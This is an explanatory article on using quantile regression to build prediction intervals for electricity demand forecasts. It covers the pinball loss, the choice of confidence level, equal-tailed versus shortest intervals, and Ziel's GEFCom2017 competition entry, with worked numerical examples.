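# Quantile Regression for Electricity Demand Forecasts and the Choice of Confidence Level

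## What a load forecast with an interval says

Quantile regression is a statistical method for estimating chosen points of a probability distribution. Electricity forecasters use it to estimate, for example, the level that future demand has a 95 percent chance of staying below. Grid operators must match generation to demand at every moment, so they need to know how far demand may differ from the forecast, which a single expected figure doesn't show. Two estimated points, one low and one high, form a range with a stated probability of containing actual demand, and someone has to choose that probability.

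For most of its history, the electricity industry used single-value load forecasts. In their review *Probabilistic electric load forecasting*, Hong and Fan (2016) attribute the newer interest in probabilistic forecasts to market competition, ageing infrastructure and the integration of renewable generation.

Suppose a grid operator forecasts at noon today that the load at 18:00 tomorrow will be 42 GW, with a 90 percent interval from 39 to 46 GW. This example contains most of the subject's vocabulary.

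### The terms in the forecast

Load is electricity demand over a period such as an hour, in kilowatts, megawatts or gigawatts. Nobody meters all of it directly. Elia, Belgium's grid operator, publishes a dataset called *Measured and forecasted total load on the Belgian grid (Historical data)*, in which total load means all electrical loads on Elia's grid and the distribution systems connected to it, plus estimated power losses. Elia compiles the figure from measurements, computation and extrapolation, so the "actual" load that forecasters compare with their forecasts is partly an estimate.

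Net load is load minus wind and solar generation. If load is 42 GW tomorrow at 18:00 and wind and solar plants produce 9 GW, net load is 33 GW, which other power stations, storage and imports must supply. Net load needs its own interval forecast because errors in the wind and solar forecasts can add to the load error or offset it. Subtracting 9 GW from both ends of the load interval would therefore give an interval of the wrong width.

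The horizon is the time between when a forecast is made and the time it is for, here 30 hours. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, notes that errors grow with the horizon for nearly all methods, because the errors of each step accumulate. The same operator's forecast for 13:00 today should therefore have a much narrower interval.

A quantile is a value that the outcome falls at or below with a given probability, called the quantile level τ. In the example, 39 GW is the 0.05 quantile and 46 GW is the 0.95 quantile. The 0.5 quantile is the median. Some planners instead state the probability that demand will exceed a value. AEMO's *MT PASA Process Description*, which sets out how Australia's market operator checks whether supply will be adequate over the coming 24 months, requires tests at 10 percent and 50 percent "probability of exceedance" demand. These are the 0.90 and 0.50 quantiles.

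The quantiles in the example are conditional, meaning they depend on what the operator knows at noon, such as the hour being forecast, the temperature forecast and recent load. If the evening weather forecast turns colder, they all change. The 0.95 quantile of last year's hourly loads doesn't take this information into account, so it would help little in planning for tomorrow at 18:00.

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the future load with a stated probability, called the nominal coverage, which is 90 percent here. Held-out observations are later than the training data, and the forecaster uses them only for testing. Empirical coverage is the share of them that fall inside their intervals. A load of 47 GW tomorrow would not prove the interval wrong, since one load in ten should fall outside. But if only 820 of 1,000 such intervals contained the load, empirical coverage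 would be 82 percent and the intervals would be too narrow. Chatfield reports that prediction intervals do tend to be too narrow. Models usually perform worse on new data than their fit to old data suggests, partly because the forecaster may have picked the wrong model and partly because conditions change.

The probability also applies to each hour separately. An operator who issues 24 hourly intervals at 90 percent should expect an average of 2.4 misses a day. If misses were independent, at least one would occur on 92 percent of days. Forecast errors persist from hour to hour, so misses cluster and the share of days with a miss is lower, but still well above 10 percent.

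### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

A confidence interval concerns a fixed but unknown parameter, for example the long-run average load at 18:00 on winter weekdays. A prediction interval concerns a future value, which is itself random. The difference in width can be very large. Suppose an analyst has 400 comparable evenings whose loads scatter around their mean with a standard deviation σ of 2 GW. The variance of the estimated mean is σ²/n, which gives a standard error of 0.1 GW and a 90 percent confidence interval of less than 0.2 GW either side. For the next evening's load, as lecture notes from WPI (Worcester Polytechnic Institute) show, the variance of the new observation comes on top:

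σ²/n + σ² = σ²(1 + 1/n)

The 90 percent prediction interval then extends about 3.3 GW either side of the forecast. More data shrink the confidence interval towards zero, but the prediction interval cannot get narrower than the scatter of individual evenings allows.

Forecasters use these terms more loosely in practice than in theory. The load forecaster Tao Hong, in the blog post *prediction interval confidence interval* (2014), points out that many load forecasting papers add a normal error distribution to a point forecast and call the result a confidence interval, which Hong describes as "a typical misuse". Elia publishes the 0.10 and 0.90 quantiles of Belgian load as the limits of an "80% confidence interval". It is also common to combine the two terms. For example, *CVaR-Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) defines a prediction interval "at confidence level κ" and uses it as the range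 of loads that the schedule of a small local grid must withstand.

The habit probably survives because the two calculations look alike. Both traditionally take an estimate, add and subtract a multiple of a standard error, and attach a probability written 1−α. Conventions also differ between disciplines. Chatfield cites a well-known forecasting textbook by the economists Granger and Newbold that uses "confidence interval" for forecasts. "Confidence level" is now the usual name for the nominal coverage of a prediction interval, and the term is harmless as long as the reader remembers that the interval is for a future load.

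### From confidence level to quantiles

A confidence level alone does not determine an interval. The range from the 0.02 to the 0.92 quantile contains 90 percent of the probability, and so does the range from the 0.05 to the 0.95 quantile. The usual choice is the equal-tailed interval, which *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) defines as the range from the α/2 quantile to the 1−α/2 quantile. For a 90 percent interval, α is 0.10, which leaves 5 percent of the probability on each side.

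| Confidence level | Lower quantile | Upper quantile | Chance that load exceeds the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 95% | 0.025 | 0.975 | 2.5% |
| 99% | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.5% |

The last column matters to anyone worried mainly about a shortage. An operator who prepares for 46 GW in the example accepts a 5 percent risk of higher load, not 10 percent.

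An equal-tailed interval can extend further on one side of the expected load than on the other. The example interval reaches 3 GW below the expected load and 4 GW above it, which is appropriate if the operator thinks large surprises are more likely on the high side. Brehmer and Gneiting also discuss the shortest interval with the required coverage, which can differ from the equal-tailed one when the distribution is lopsided. The equal-tailed interval has the practical advantage that forecasting it means forecasting two quantiles, which is what quantile regression does.

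### Why load is uncertain

Temperature drives much of the variation in load wherever people heat or cool with electricity, and load forecasters have to rely on forecasts of it. In *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026) studied French national load using three sets of weather forecasts. The differences between the temperature forecasts had standard deviations of 0.57 to 0.74°C. When the load model used one set at a time, its root-mean-square error (a typical error size that gives large misses extra weight) was 1,000 to 1,072 MW in 2024 at a 24-hour horizon. Averaging the three resulting load forecasts reduced the error to 957 MW. Averaging removes only the errors that the weather forecasts do not share, so weather may explain more of the remaining error than this gain suggests.

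Calendar effects are more predictable, but not completely. French load is lower on Saturdays than on weekdays, lower still on Sundays, and drops in August. Public holidays, and the working days that people take off between a holiday and a weekend, are harder to predict because the model has few past examples to fit. People's behaviour also varies in ways that the calendar doesn't capture, mostly when they are awake.

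Rooftop solar panels also make load harder to forecast. Their output supplies the house first, so demand on the grid falls on a bright day, and an error in the cloud forecast becomes an error in the load forecast. *GEFCom2017* (Hong, 2016), the announcement of an international forecasting competition, listed rooftop solar, electric vehicles and batteries among the technologies that were already challenging the industry's operating practices. A large new user such as a data centre can raise load by a step that has no precedent in the training data, and the date of the increase may slip.

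The size of the uncertainty varies with the hour and the season. *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts* (Möbius, Watermeyer and colleagues, 2023) examined the grid operators' day-ahead load forecasts for Germany and Luxembourg from 2016 to 2019. The middle 90 percent of errors spanned 5.6 GW at 11 p.m. and 7.7 GW at 1 p.m. *Interpretable modeling for short- and medium-term electricity load forecasting* (2020) attributes the larger daytime variance to the uncertainty of human behaviour. *Lasso estimation for GEFCom2014 probabilistic electric load forecasting* (2016) notes that errors usually vary less in low-load seasons, as they do at night.

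Aggregation has a stronger effect than either. When many households draw power from the same network, their individual quirks partly cancel. If each of n households has an independent error with standard deviation s, a shared error with standard deviation c (from a wrong temperature forecast, say) and a mean load m, the relative error of the total is

√(s²/n + c²) / m

The household term shrinks as n grows and the shared term does not, so relative error falls towards a floor. *Distribution System Load and Forecast Model* (2014) found this pattern in data from the Californian utility PG&E, with a floor of 6.47 percent for day-ahead forecasts. Haben, Arora and colleagues (2021) show in *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* that demand profiles in Irish smart meter data are fairly smooth above about 100 households and increasingly spiky below that. A low-voltage feeder, the cable that serves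 a few streets, connects about 50 households on average. If interval width is expressed as a percentage of load, a width that suits a country would be far too narrow for a feeder.

### Why one fixed error band can mislead

The simplest way to produce an interval is to assume normally distributed errors, take the standard deviation σ of past errors, and add ±1.645σ to every point forecast. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, describes early methods, which often assumed normal errors and used intervals of fixed width.

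The German forecast errors that Möbius and colleagues report, actual load minus forecast, average 0.88 GW with a standard deviation of 2.15 GW. A normal 90 percent band around that average runs from −2.66 to +4.42 GW. It fits well over all hours together, where the true 5 and 95 percent points are −2.48 and +4.29 GW. At 1 p.m., however, those points are −2.98 and +4.74 GW, so more than a tenth of the errors at that hour fall outside the band. At 11 p.m. they are −1.93 and +3.71 GW, and the band is wider than necessary. On Mondays the 95 percent point is +5.11 GW, so more than 5 percent of errors exceed the band's upper limit.

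So the band has the right coverage on average, but not at many of the times when someone has to use it. *Model diagnostics and forecast evaluation for quantiles* similarly distinguishes unconditional calibration, the classical check on overall coverage, from conditional calibration, which is a stronger requirement.

Assuming that forecast errors are normally distributed is a separate problem. *Scalable visualisation methods for modern Generalized Additive Models* (2018) examined the errors of a load model built on the normal distribution and found them fat-tailed and skewed to the left, with a spread that rose and fell in cycles. The largest over-forecast in the German data, 20.4 GW, lies almost ten standard deviations from the mean, which would be extremely unlikely under a normal distribution. Some such extremes may be faults in the data, but a forecaster cannot assume they all are. The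 problem is worse for small networks. In the PG&E data, errors looked normal only beyond about 500 users.

de Vilmarest and colleagues, who call a normal distribution with fixed variance "often too rigid", measured what a more flexible spread is worth. They kept the normal shape but let the variance depend on holidays, time of year, temperature and cloud cover. Averaged over all quantile levels, the forecast improved by only 1.2 percent. At the 0.01 and 0.99 levels the pinball loss, the error measure that quantile regression minimises, fell by 14 and 11 percent. The choice therefore matters most to people who want high confidence levels. Quantile regression goes a step further and drops the normal shape too, estimating each limit separately from the inputs.

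### What goes into the forecast and who uses it

Most load models use the hour, the type of day, a temperature forecast and lagged load (the load at an earlier time, such as the same hour yesterday). The French model adds cloud cover, school holidays, a long-term trend, a price signal to consumers and moving averages of past temperature. Lagged load is useful because forecast errors persist. Möbius and colleagues cut the mean squared error of the German forecasts by 26 percent with a model that used only the history of loads and forecasts. Inputs that improve national forecasts may not help with local ones. Haben and colleagues describe a study of 100 low-voltage feeders in which temperature had little influence on forecast accuracy.

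Every input must be available when the operator issues the forecast. If a developer trains and tests a model on measured temperatures, its intervals will be too narrow in daily use because they do not account for errors in the weather forecast.

Electricity suppliers mainly want day-ahead forecasts because they buy most of their power for the next day on the spot market. An interval shows them how much they might have to buy or sell at short notice. Grid operators also need forecasts from a few minutes to a few hours ahead to keep the system in balance, and planners such as AEMO look months ahead to see whether supply would cover unusually high demand. Some operators also use quantiles of net load to decide how much generating or storage capacity to keep in reserve in case net load differs from its forecast.

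## Estimating a conditional quantile of load

A forecaster can find a quantile of past loads by sorting them and counting up from the lowest. Sorting is little help when the quantile has to depend on temperature, recent load and the hour, because hardly any two past hours share the same values of all three. Quantile regression instead finds the quantile by solving a minimisation problem, much as the mean can be found by minimising the sum of squared distances to the data. This method still works when the quantile is a formula with several inputs rather than a single number.

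### The pinball loss

The quantity to minimise is the pinball loss. For an actual load y, a forecast q and a quantile level τ, it equals

τ(y − q) if the load is at or above the forecast

(1 − τ)(q − y) if the load is below the forecast

At τ = 0.95, each gigawatt of under-forecast adds 0.95 to the loss and each gigawatt of over-forecast adds 0.05. The penalty for under-forecasting is 19 times as large, so the best forecast is high. At τ = 0.5, the two penalties are equal and the best forecast is the median.

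Calculus shows how high the forecast should be. Let Y be the uncertain load and F(q) the probability that it falls at or below q. The expected loss is

L(q) = τ E(max(Y − q, 0)) + (1 − τ) E(max(q − Y, 0))

Suppose the forecaster raises q slightly. The first term shrinks in proportion to the probability that load exceeds q, which is 1 − F(q). The second term grows in proportion to F(q). The derivative is therefore

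L′(q) = −τ(1 − F(q)) + (1 − τ)F(q) = F(q) − τ

Setting the derivative to zero gives F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the τ-quantile. The derivative is negative below that point and positive above it, so the point is a minimum. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves the same result for distributions with a positive density at the quantile. The distribution doesn't have to be normal or symmetric.

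With real data, the forecaster minimizes the total loss over past observations instead of the expected loss. Suppose five comparable evenings had loads of 40, 42, 45, 50 and 60 GW, and the forecaster wants the 0.7 quantile.

| Forecast (GW) | Sum of under-forecasts (GW) | Sum of over-forecasts (GW) | Total loss at τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 29 | 2 | 20.9 |
| 45 | 20 | 8 | 16.4 |
| 50 | 10 | 23 | 13.9 |
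| 60 | 0 | 63 | 18.9 |

The estimate is 50 GW. Values between those in the table can't do better, because the total loss is linear between data points. From 45 to 50, each extra gigawatt in the forecast adds 0.3 to the total loss for each of the three loads below the forecast and subtracts 0.7 for each of the two above, so the loss falls by 0.5. Beyond 50, four loads are below the forecast and one is above, so each extra gigawatt raises the loss by 0.5.

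At τ = 0.6 the penalties balance between 45 and 50, so every value in that range gives the same loss. Koenker (2017) notes in *Quantile regression 40 years on* that statisticians conventionally take the smallest. Ties like this matter little in large samples, where neighbouring observations lie close together.

The slopes depend on how many loads lie on each side of the forecast, not on how far away they are. If the highest load had been 80 GW instead of 60 GW, the 0.7 quantile would still be 50 GW, while the mean would rise from 47.4 to 51.4 GW. This insensitivity to extreme values is useful when a faulty meter produces an absurd reading, but it also means that the 0.7 quantile doesn't show how high load gets on the worst evenings.

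### A separate line for each level

The next step is to let the quantile depend on inputs. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, extended the minimisation from a single number to a linear formula. If x is a list of inputs, starting with the constant 1, the conditional quantile of load is

Q(τ | x) = x₁β₁(τ) + x₂β₂(τ) + … + xₚβₚ(τ)

and the estimated coefficients are those that minimise the total pinball loss over the training data. Each level τ has its own coefficients, so a forecaster who wants nine quantiles fits the model nine times.

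The case τ = 0.5 is much older. Koenker traces it to the eighteenth century, when Boscovich and Laplace fitted lines by minimising absolute errors, and to Edgeworth a century later. Koenker knew of nobody who had thought of fitting levels other than the median before starting to work on them with Bassett in the mid-1970s. They began with the observation that, if the formula contains a constant, the fitted surface divides the training data in nearly the right proportions. With n observations, p coefficients and N observations strictly below the fit,

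N/n ≤ τ ≤ (N + p)/n

as long as no more than p observations lie exactly on the fit. In the example above, n is 5, p is 1 and N is 3, so τ = 0.7 lies between 0.6 and 0.8. With thousands of observations and a few dozen coefficients the two bounds are about a percentage point apart. The guarantee covers only the training data, so it is no substitute for a test on held-out data.

The advantage over a fixed error band is that slopes can differ between levels. Take a system with a lot of air conditioning, and let t be the number of degrees by which the temperature exceeds 20°C. Suppose the fitted quantiles of afternoon load, in gigawatts, are

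Q(0.05) = 30.4 + 0.64t

Q(0.50) = 32.0 + 0.80t

Q(0.95) = 33.6 + 0.96t

| Temperature | 0.05 quantile | Median | 0.95 quantile | Width of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 30.4 GW | 32.0 GW | 33.6 GW | 3.2 GW |
| 25°C | 33.6 GW | 36.0 GW | 38.4 GW | 4.8 GW |
| 30°C | 36.8 GW | 40.0 GW | 43.2 GW | 6.4 GW |
| 35°C | 40.0 GW | 44.0 GW | 48.0 GW | 8.0 GW |

Each extra degree raises the upper limit by 0.96 GW and the lower limit by 0.64 GW, so the interval widens by 0.32 GW per degree. It may widen because the forecaster can't tell in advance how many households will run their air conditioners all day in a heatwave and how many will be away. Because the two lines have different slopes, they cross, in this case at 10°C. Below that temperature the "upper" limit would lie under the "lower" one, so the equations are only usable on warm days.

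*Linear Model and Extensions* relates the slopes to the errors. If load equals a linear formula plus an error whose spread never changes, the quantile lines are parallel and only the constant differs between levels. If the spread itself grows linearly with the inputs, each coefficient becomes

β(τ) = β + γ g(τ)

where β is the coefficient for the mean, γ measures how fast the spread grows with that input, and g(τ) is the τ-quantile of the standardised error. The example above fits this pattern. Its errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 GW at 20°C that rises by 0.1 GW per degree. The 0.95 quantile of a standard normal variable is 1.645, and 0.80 + 0.1 × 1.645 is about 0.96.

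Real data can show the same fanning out. The standard example in Koenker's *Quantile Regression in R*, the guide to a widely used software package, is the food spending of 235 working-class Belgian households in the nineteenth century. An extra franc of income goes with 0.34 francs more food spending at the 0.05 quantile, 0.56 at the median and 0.71 at the 0.95 quantile, so food spending varies more among richer households.

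### The fit as a linear programme

The pinball loss has a corner at zero error, so the usual method of setting derivatives to zero and solving for the coefficients doesn't give a formula for them. But because the loss consists of two straight pieces, the fit can take the form of a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

minimise τ(u₁ + … + uₙ) + (1 − τ)(v₁ + … + vₙ)

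subject to yᵢ = xᵢ·b + uᵢ − vᵢ, with uᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢ ≥ 0, for every observation i

Here yᵢ is the load in past hour i and xᵢ is the list of inputs for that hour. The vector b holds the coefficients, which may be positive or negative, and xᵢ·b is the fitted quantile. uᵢ is the amount by which the load exceeded the fit, and vᵢ is the amount by which it fell short. The solver finds b and all the uᵢ and vᵢ together.

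At most one of uᵢ and vᵢ is positive in the solution. If both were positive, subtracting the same amount from each would still satisfy the constraint and would lower the objective by τ + (1 − τ) = 1 for every gigawatt subtracted. The objective therefore equals the total pinball loss. The five-evening example has one coefficient, the constant. At b = 50, the u's are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the v's are 10, 8, 5, 0 and 0, and the objective is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 23 = 13.9, as before.

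Linear programmes have solutions at corners of the region that the constraints allow. In quantile regression, a corner corresponds to a fit that passes exactly through p of the observations, which is why the estimate in the example was one of the five loads. *Fast Algorithms for the Quantile Regression Process* (2019) describes the two standard families of solvers, simplex and interior point methods. Simplex methods do well on problems of moderate size, while interior point methods are faster on large ones.

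### What the forecaster has to assume

In linear quantile regression, the forecaster must choose the form of the quantile function. It has to be linear in the coefficients, but the inputs can be nonlinear functions of the raw data. *Probabilistic Load Forecasting via Point Forecast Feature Integration* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) plots five years of hourly load in New Hampshire against temperature and finds a V shape, with high load in both cold and hot weather. A straight line fitted to this V is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. The forecaster can fix this by replacing temperature with two inputs, such as the number of degrees above 18°C and the number below it, each with its own slope. Neural networks and tree-based models can learn such shapes from the data by minimising the same loss.

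If the form is wrong, the result still approximates the true quantile function, and *Linear Model and Extensions* cites work that treats it as the best linear approximation. The bound on N also still holds, so a badly specified 0.95 line will have about 95 percent of the training observations below it, but too many loads will lie above it in very hot and very cold weather and too few in mild weather. A check of overall coverage would miss this problem.

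The forecaster does not have to assume a distribution for the errors. The errors can be skewed or fat-tailed, and their spread can change with the inputs, provided the quantile at the chosen level still follows the formula. A model for the 0.95 quantile may be adequate even if the same formula would fit the 0.05 quantile badly.

The forecast also assumes that the relation between inputs and load persists into the forecast period, which no fitting method can ensure. Textbook standard errors, including those from the main theorem in *Linear Model and Extensions*, assume independent observations. Hourly loads are far from independent, so 8,760 hours contain much less information than 8,760 independent observations would, especially about extreme quantiles, which depend on few observations.

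### Least squares with normal errors

The usual alternative is a fixed band of normal errors around a conditional mean, which the forecaster estimates by least squares. In the notation of the linear model, its quantiles are

Q(τ | x) = x·β + σz(τ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the residuals and z(τ) is the standard normal quantile. This is a special case of the linear quantile model in which all the slopes are equal and the constants follow the normal curve.

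The restriction can make the band too wide on cool days and too narrow on hot ones, as the air-conditioning example shows. Suppose the data contain equally many days at 20, 25, 30 and 35°C. The pooled standard deviation is 1.84 GW, and the 90 percent band extends 3.0 GW either side of the mean at every temperature. The band contains 90 percent of loads over all days, but more than 99 percent at 20°C and only 77 percent at 35°C, when load is highest and the operator has the least spare capacity.

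Least squares is also sensitive to outliers. In the Belgian household data, two families with unusually low food spending for their income tilt the least squares line so much that its intercept is well above those of all the fitted quantile lines. A few corrupted meter readings on very hot days could distort a least squares load model in the same way.

When the normal model is right, though, it gives a more precise estimate from the same data. It calculates the 0.95 quantile from the mean and σ, which are estimated from every observation, whereas quantile regression relies mainly on observations near the quantile. With no inputs except the constant, the large-sample formula in *Linear Model and Extensions* implies that quantile regression needs about 1.9 times as many observations for the same precision. Bassett and Koenker's claim of efficiency comparable to least squares under normal errors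 was for estimators of the centre of the distribution.

Least squares is adequate when the residuals look roughly normal and their spread barely changes with the inputs, and it may be preferable when the history is short. The French results of de Vilmarest and colleagues suggest that it is also less risky for central levels than for extreme ones. A forecaster can check whether it is adequate by fitting the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles and comparing their slopes. If the slopes are nearly the same and the two lines lie about equally far from the median, least squares does nearly as well.

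Taking logarithms is a partial remedy, and Koenker's software guide recommends it for the common case in which spread grows with the level. A constant spread in log load is a constant percentage spread in load. Converting back is easy with quantiles because any increasing transformation of load transforms its quantiles in the same way. The 0.7 quantile of the five log loads is log 50, which converts back to 50 GW, the 0.7 quantile of load. Means don't have this property. The average of the five log loads converts back to 46.9 GW, but the average load is 47.4 GW.

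### Ziel's entry to the 2017 forecasting competition

Florian Ziel of the University of Duisburg-Essen combined these pieces in a working forecast for the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2017 (GEFCom2017). In the qualifying match, contestants forecast hourly load in New England one to two months ahead, for eight zones, for Massachusetts and for the whole region. They submitted nine quantiles for every hour, from 0.1 to 0.9, and the organisers scored them by pinball loss. *Global energy forecasting competition 2017* (Hong, Xie and Black, 2019) reports that this was the first competition in the series to require forecasts in real time, so nobody could tune a model to the loads being forecast.

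*Quantile Regression for Qualifying Match of GEFCom2017 Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (Ziel, 2018) describes a method that treats each of the ten series separately and uses about ten and a quarter years of data. The first step is to take the logarithm of load.

The second step isolates a long-term trend. Ziel fits an ordinary least squares regression of log load on the hour of the week, the time of year and temperature, and averages its residuals over the previous 52 weeks. This average shows whether demand has been drifting up or down after allowing for season and weather. Only this step uses temperature, without which a mild winter could look like a lasting fall in demand.

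Ziel assumes that the median trend will stay at its last value and estimates the uncertainty around it from past changes in the trend. A forecast two months ahead, for example, uses the quantiles of the changes over earlier two-month periods.

The third step is quantile regression of the remainder, log load minus trend. Ziel fits a separate model for each hour of the day, each of the nine levels and each of the ten series, which makes 24 × 9 × 10 = 2,160 regressions. Each has 46 coefficients:

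- seven for the days of the week;
- 11 for a smooth curve over the year, which does the work of monthly averages without jumps between months;
- 28 that let the weekly pattern change with the seasons, by multiplying each of the seven days by four annual waves.

In New England, summer peaks can occur from about 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., while winter peaks come between about 4 and 9 p.m. Because each quantile level has its own coefficients, the width of the interval can also vary by hour, day and season.

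Each regression is a linear programme with 46 coefficients, plus one u and one v for each of the 3,742 training days. By Koenker's bound, the share of training days strictly below each fitted quantile is at most 1.2 percentage points less than τ. Ziel points out that the fit is equivalent to maximum likelihood with errors from an asymmetric Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and two exponential tails. The quantile estimates do not depend on the actual errors having that distribution.

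The last step adds the trend and remainder quantiles at the same level and converts the sum from log load back to megawatts. The conversion is exact, but the addition is an approximation because the quantiles add up only if the trend and remainder always rise and fall together. Ziel calls the addition "sloppy" but kept it because it had improved the forecasts in earlier tests. The error is probably small. The range from the 0.1 to the 0.9 quantile is about 0.1 for the remainder, or roughly 10 percent of load, and less than 0.008 for the trend. If the two were independent and roughly normal, the correct combined range would be about 0.100, and addition would give at most 0.108.

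Temperature strongly affects load, but Ziel left it out of the main regression because the forecasts were for at least a month ahead, and no weather forecast is precise at that horizon. The calendar already accounts for January being colder than April. The effect of an unusually cold January ends up in the spread between the quantiles, which is appropriate if nobody can predict it. Ziel omitted recent load because its influence fades well before a month has passed. Both omissions would be serious mistakes in a day-ahead forecast. Ziel also ignored public holidays, although the rules allowed contestants to use them and their dates are known in advance.

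The organisers compared each entry with their Vanilla benchmark, which runs temperatures from many past years through an ordinary regression model to produce a range of loads. The results for New England as a whole were as follows.

| Month forecast (2017) | Ziel's pinball loss | Benchmark's pinball loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 358 MW | 403 MW | 11.0% |
| February | 369 MW | 402 MW | 8.1% |
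| March | 347 MW | 352 MW | 1.5% |
| April | 180 MW | 203 MW | 11.2% |

Two of the six rounds repeated February and March with newer data available, and Ziel's scores didn't change. Across all rounds and series, the entry beat the benchmark in 90 percent of cases. The largest gains were in Maine, at 37 percent in January and 47 percent in April. In New Hampshire, the benchmark was better in March.

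Ziel reports placing second in the open track, where contestants could use any data, and fourth in the defined-data track, which restricted them to a common set. About 100 teams took part in the qualifying match. IEEE (2017), the engineering society behind the competition, lists Ziel among the three winners of the open track. For the defined-data track it lists four other teams, one of them added after the organisers corrected a scoring error. Smyl and Hua (2019), in *Machine learning methods for GEFCom2017 probabilistic load forecasting*, report that their team, third on that list, came third, so the list is probably in order of rank. Ziel's fourth place may therefore date from before the correction.

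A linear model with no weather forecast and no holidays finished close to Smyl and Hua's ensemble of neural networks and tree-based models. The result covers four months in one region, at a horizon where the more elaborate models had little extra information to use. The test included no quantile below 0.1 or above 0.9, so its widest interval was 80 percent. Ziel thought the most promising improvement was to allow for structural changes in the long-term trend, and noted that other parts of the model also vary over time. Solar power, for example, had grown quickly in Massachusetts, and a model that gives equal weight to ten years of history will be slow to reflect the change in daytime load.

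## Turning fitted quantiles into prediction intervals

Among Ziel's nine quantiles for each hour of New England load, three pairs bound a 60 percent interval: 0.1 and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.3 and 0.9. In general, for a confidence level of 1 − α, the forecaster can pick any lower level a between 0 and α and use the interval

from Q(a | x) to Q(a + 1 − α | x)

If both quantiles are correct, load has a probability of 1 − α of falling between them, whatever the value of a. Infinitely many pairs are possible, and the resulting intervals differ in width and in how often load falls above them rather than below.

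### Equal-tailed and shortest intervals

If the distribution is symmetric with a single peak, the equal-tailed interval is also the shortest. Suppose instead that the load on a small feeder at 18:00 has a median of 50 kW, and its logarithm is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. The upper tail is then much longer than the lower one.

| Quantile levels | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width | Chance that load exceeds the upper limit |
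|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.91 | 15.6 kW | 97.7 kW | 82.1 kW | 9% |
| 0.02 and 0.92 | 17.9 kW | 100.9 kW | 83.0 kW | 8% |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 22.0 kW | 113.8 kW | 91.8 kW | 5% |
| 0.08 and 0.98 | 24.8 kW | 139.6 kW | 114.8 kW | 2% |

All four intervals have 90 percent coverage, and the first is almost exactly the shortest possible. The equal-tailed interval is longer because a load near its lower limit of 22 kW is about five times as likely as one near its upper limit of 114 kW. Lowering the bottom limit by 1 kW therefore lets the forecaster lower the top limit by about 5 kW without losing coverage. Moving both limits down in this way shortens the interval until loads at the two limits are equally likely.

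The shortest interval is 11 percent narrower than the equal-tailed one, but the chance of a load above the upper limit rises from 5 to 9 percent. This makes the shortest interval a worse choice for an engineer who uses the upper limit to check whether a transformer will overload.

The shortest interval is also harder to estimate. The forecaster has to fit many pairs of quantiles and compare their widths, and the search tends to select pairs that look narrow only because of estimation error. In this example, the forecaster also has to estimate the 0.01 quantile, which depends on very few observations. Which interval is shortest depends on the scale, too. For the logarithm of this load, it is the equal-tailed interval, so a forecaster who models log load, as Ziel did, and converts the shortest interval back to kilowatts gets a width of 92 kW instead of 82 kW.

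The shortest interval is also hard to test. Brehmer and Gneiting show that, in practically relevant settings, it has no consistent score, that is, no score that the correct forecast optimises on average. The equal-tailed interval does have one, the Winkler score, which is the width plus 2/α times the distance by which the load misses the interval. Lower scores are better. For the feeder, the expected Winkler score is 125 kW for the equal-tailed interval and 134 kW for the shortest.

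### Choosing the pair from data

The calculations so far assume correct quantiles, which forecasters never have. Suppose 7 percent of held-out loads fall below the fitted 0.05 quantile and 8 percent lie above the fitted 0.95 quantile. The interval between these quantiles then covers 85 percent of the loads instead of the intended 90 percent. The interval between the fitted 0.03 and 0.97 quantiles might come closer to 90 percent.

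Zhang, Quan and Srinivasan (2018), in *Parallel and reliable probabilistic load forecasting via quantile regression forest*, argue that the usual direct way of choosing the two quantiles that bound an interval cannot guarantee the interval's reliability. They propose an alternative called quantile determination, which "considerably alleviated" the problem in their case studies, though this result does not guarantee reliability. They also report that their quantile forecasts were more accurate than those of state-of-the-art methods and took less computation.

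The quantiles in that study come from a quantile regression forest, a large set of decision trees, each of which groups past hours with similar inputs. For a new hour, the forest gives most weight to the past hours that often land in the same group, and the forecaster reads the quantiles off the weighted distribution of their loads. One fit supplies quantiles at every level, and because the trees do not depend on one another, a computer can grow them in parallel. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) points out that the quantiles cannot go beyond values in the training data. In a record heatwave, even the forest's 0.99 quantile could not exceed the highest load in that data, so no choice of quantile pair would give an interval that extends above it.

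In *Optimal Adaptive Prediction Intervals for Electricity Load Forecasting in Distribution Systems*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2022) let a learning algorithm choose a pair of quantile levels every hour. With three options at 90 percent confidence, the lower level can be 0.025, 0.05 or 0.075, and the upper level is 0.90 higher. A separate small neural network forecasts each of the six quantiles from the previous 168 hours of load. Once the actual load is known, the algorithm computes the Winkler score, updates the two networks it used and adjusts its preference among the pairs.

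They tested the method on the combined hourly load of 251 London smart-meter customers in 2013, forecasting one hour ahead. Choosing the quantile pair gave no consistent gain over the equal-tailed pair for load at 95 percent confidence. For net load, which they calculated by subtracting wind output from load, it improved the score by at most about 5 percent at 90 percent confidence.

The skewness of net load, to which Zhang, Wen and colleagues attribute the gain, cannot explain it alone. The correct equal-tailed interval has the lowest expected Winkler score however skewed the distribution is, as in the feeder example, so if the networks had estimated the quantiles correctly, no other pair could have done better on average. More likely, the algorithm offset errors in the fitted quantiles.

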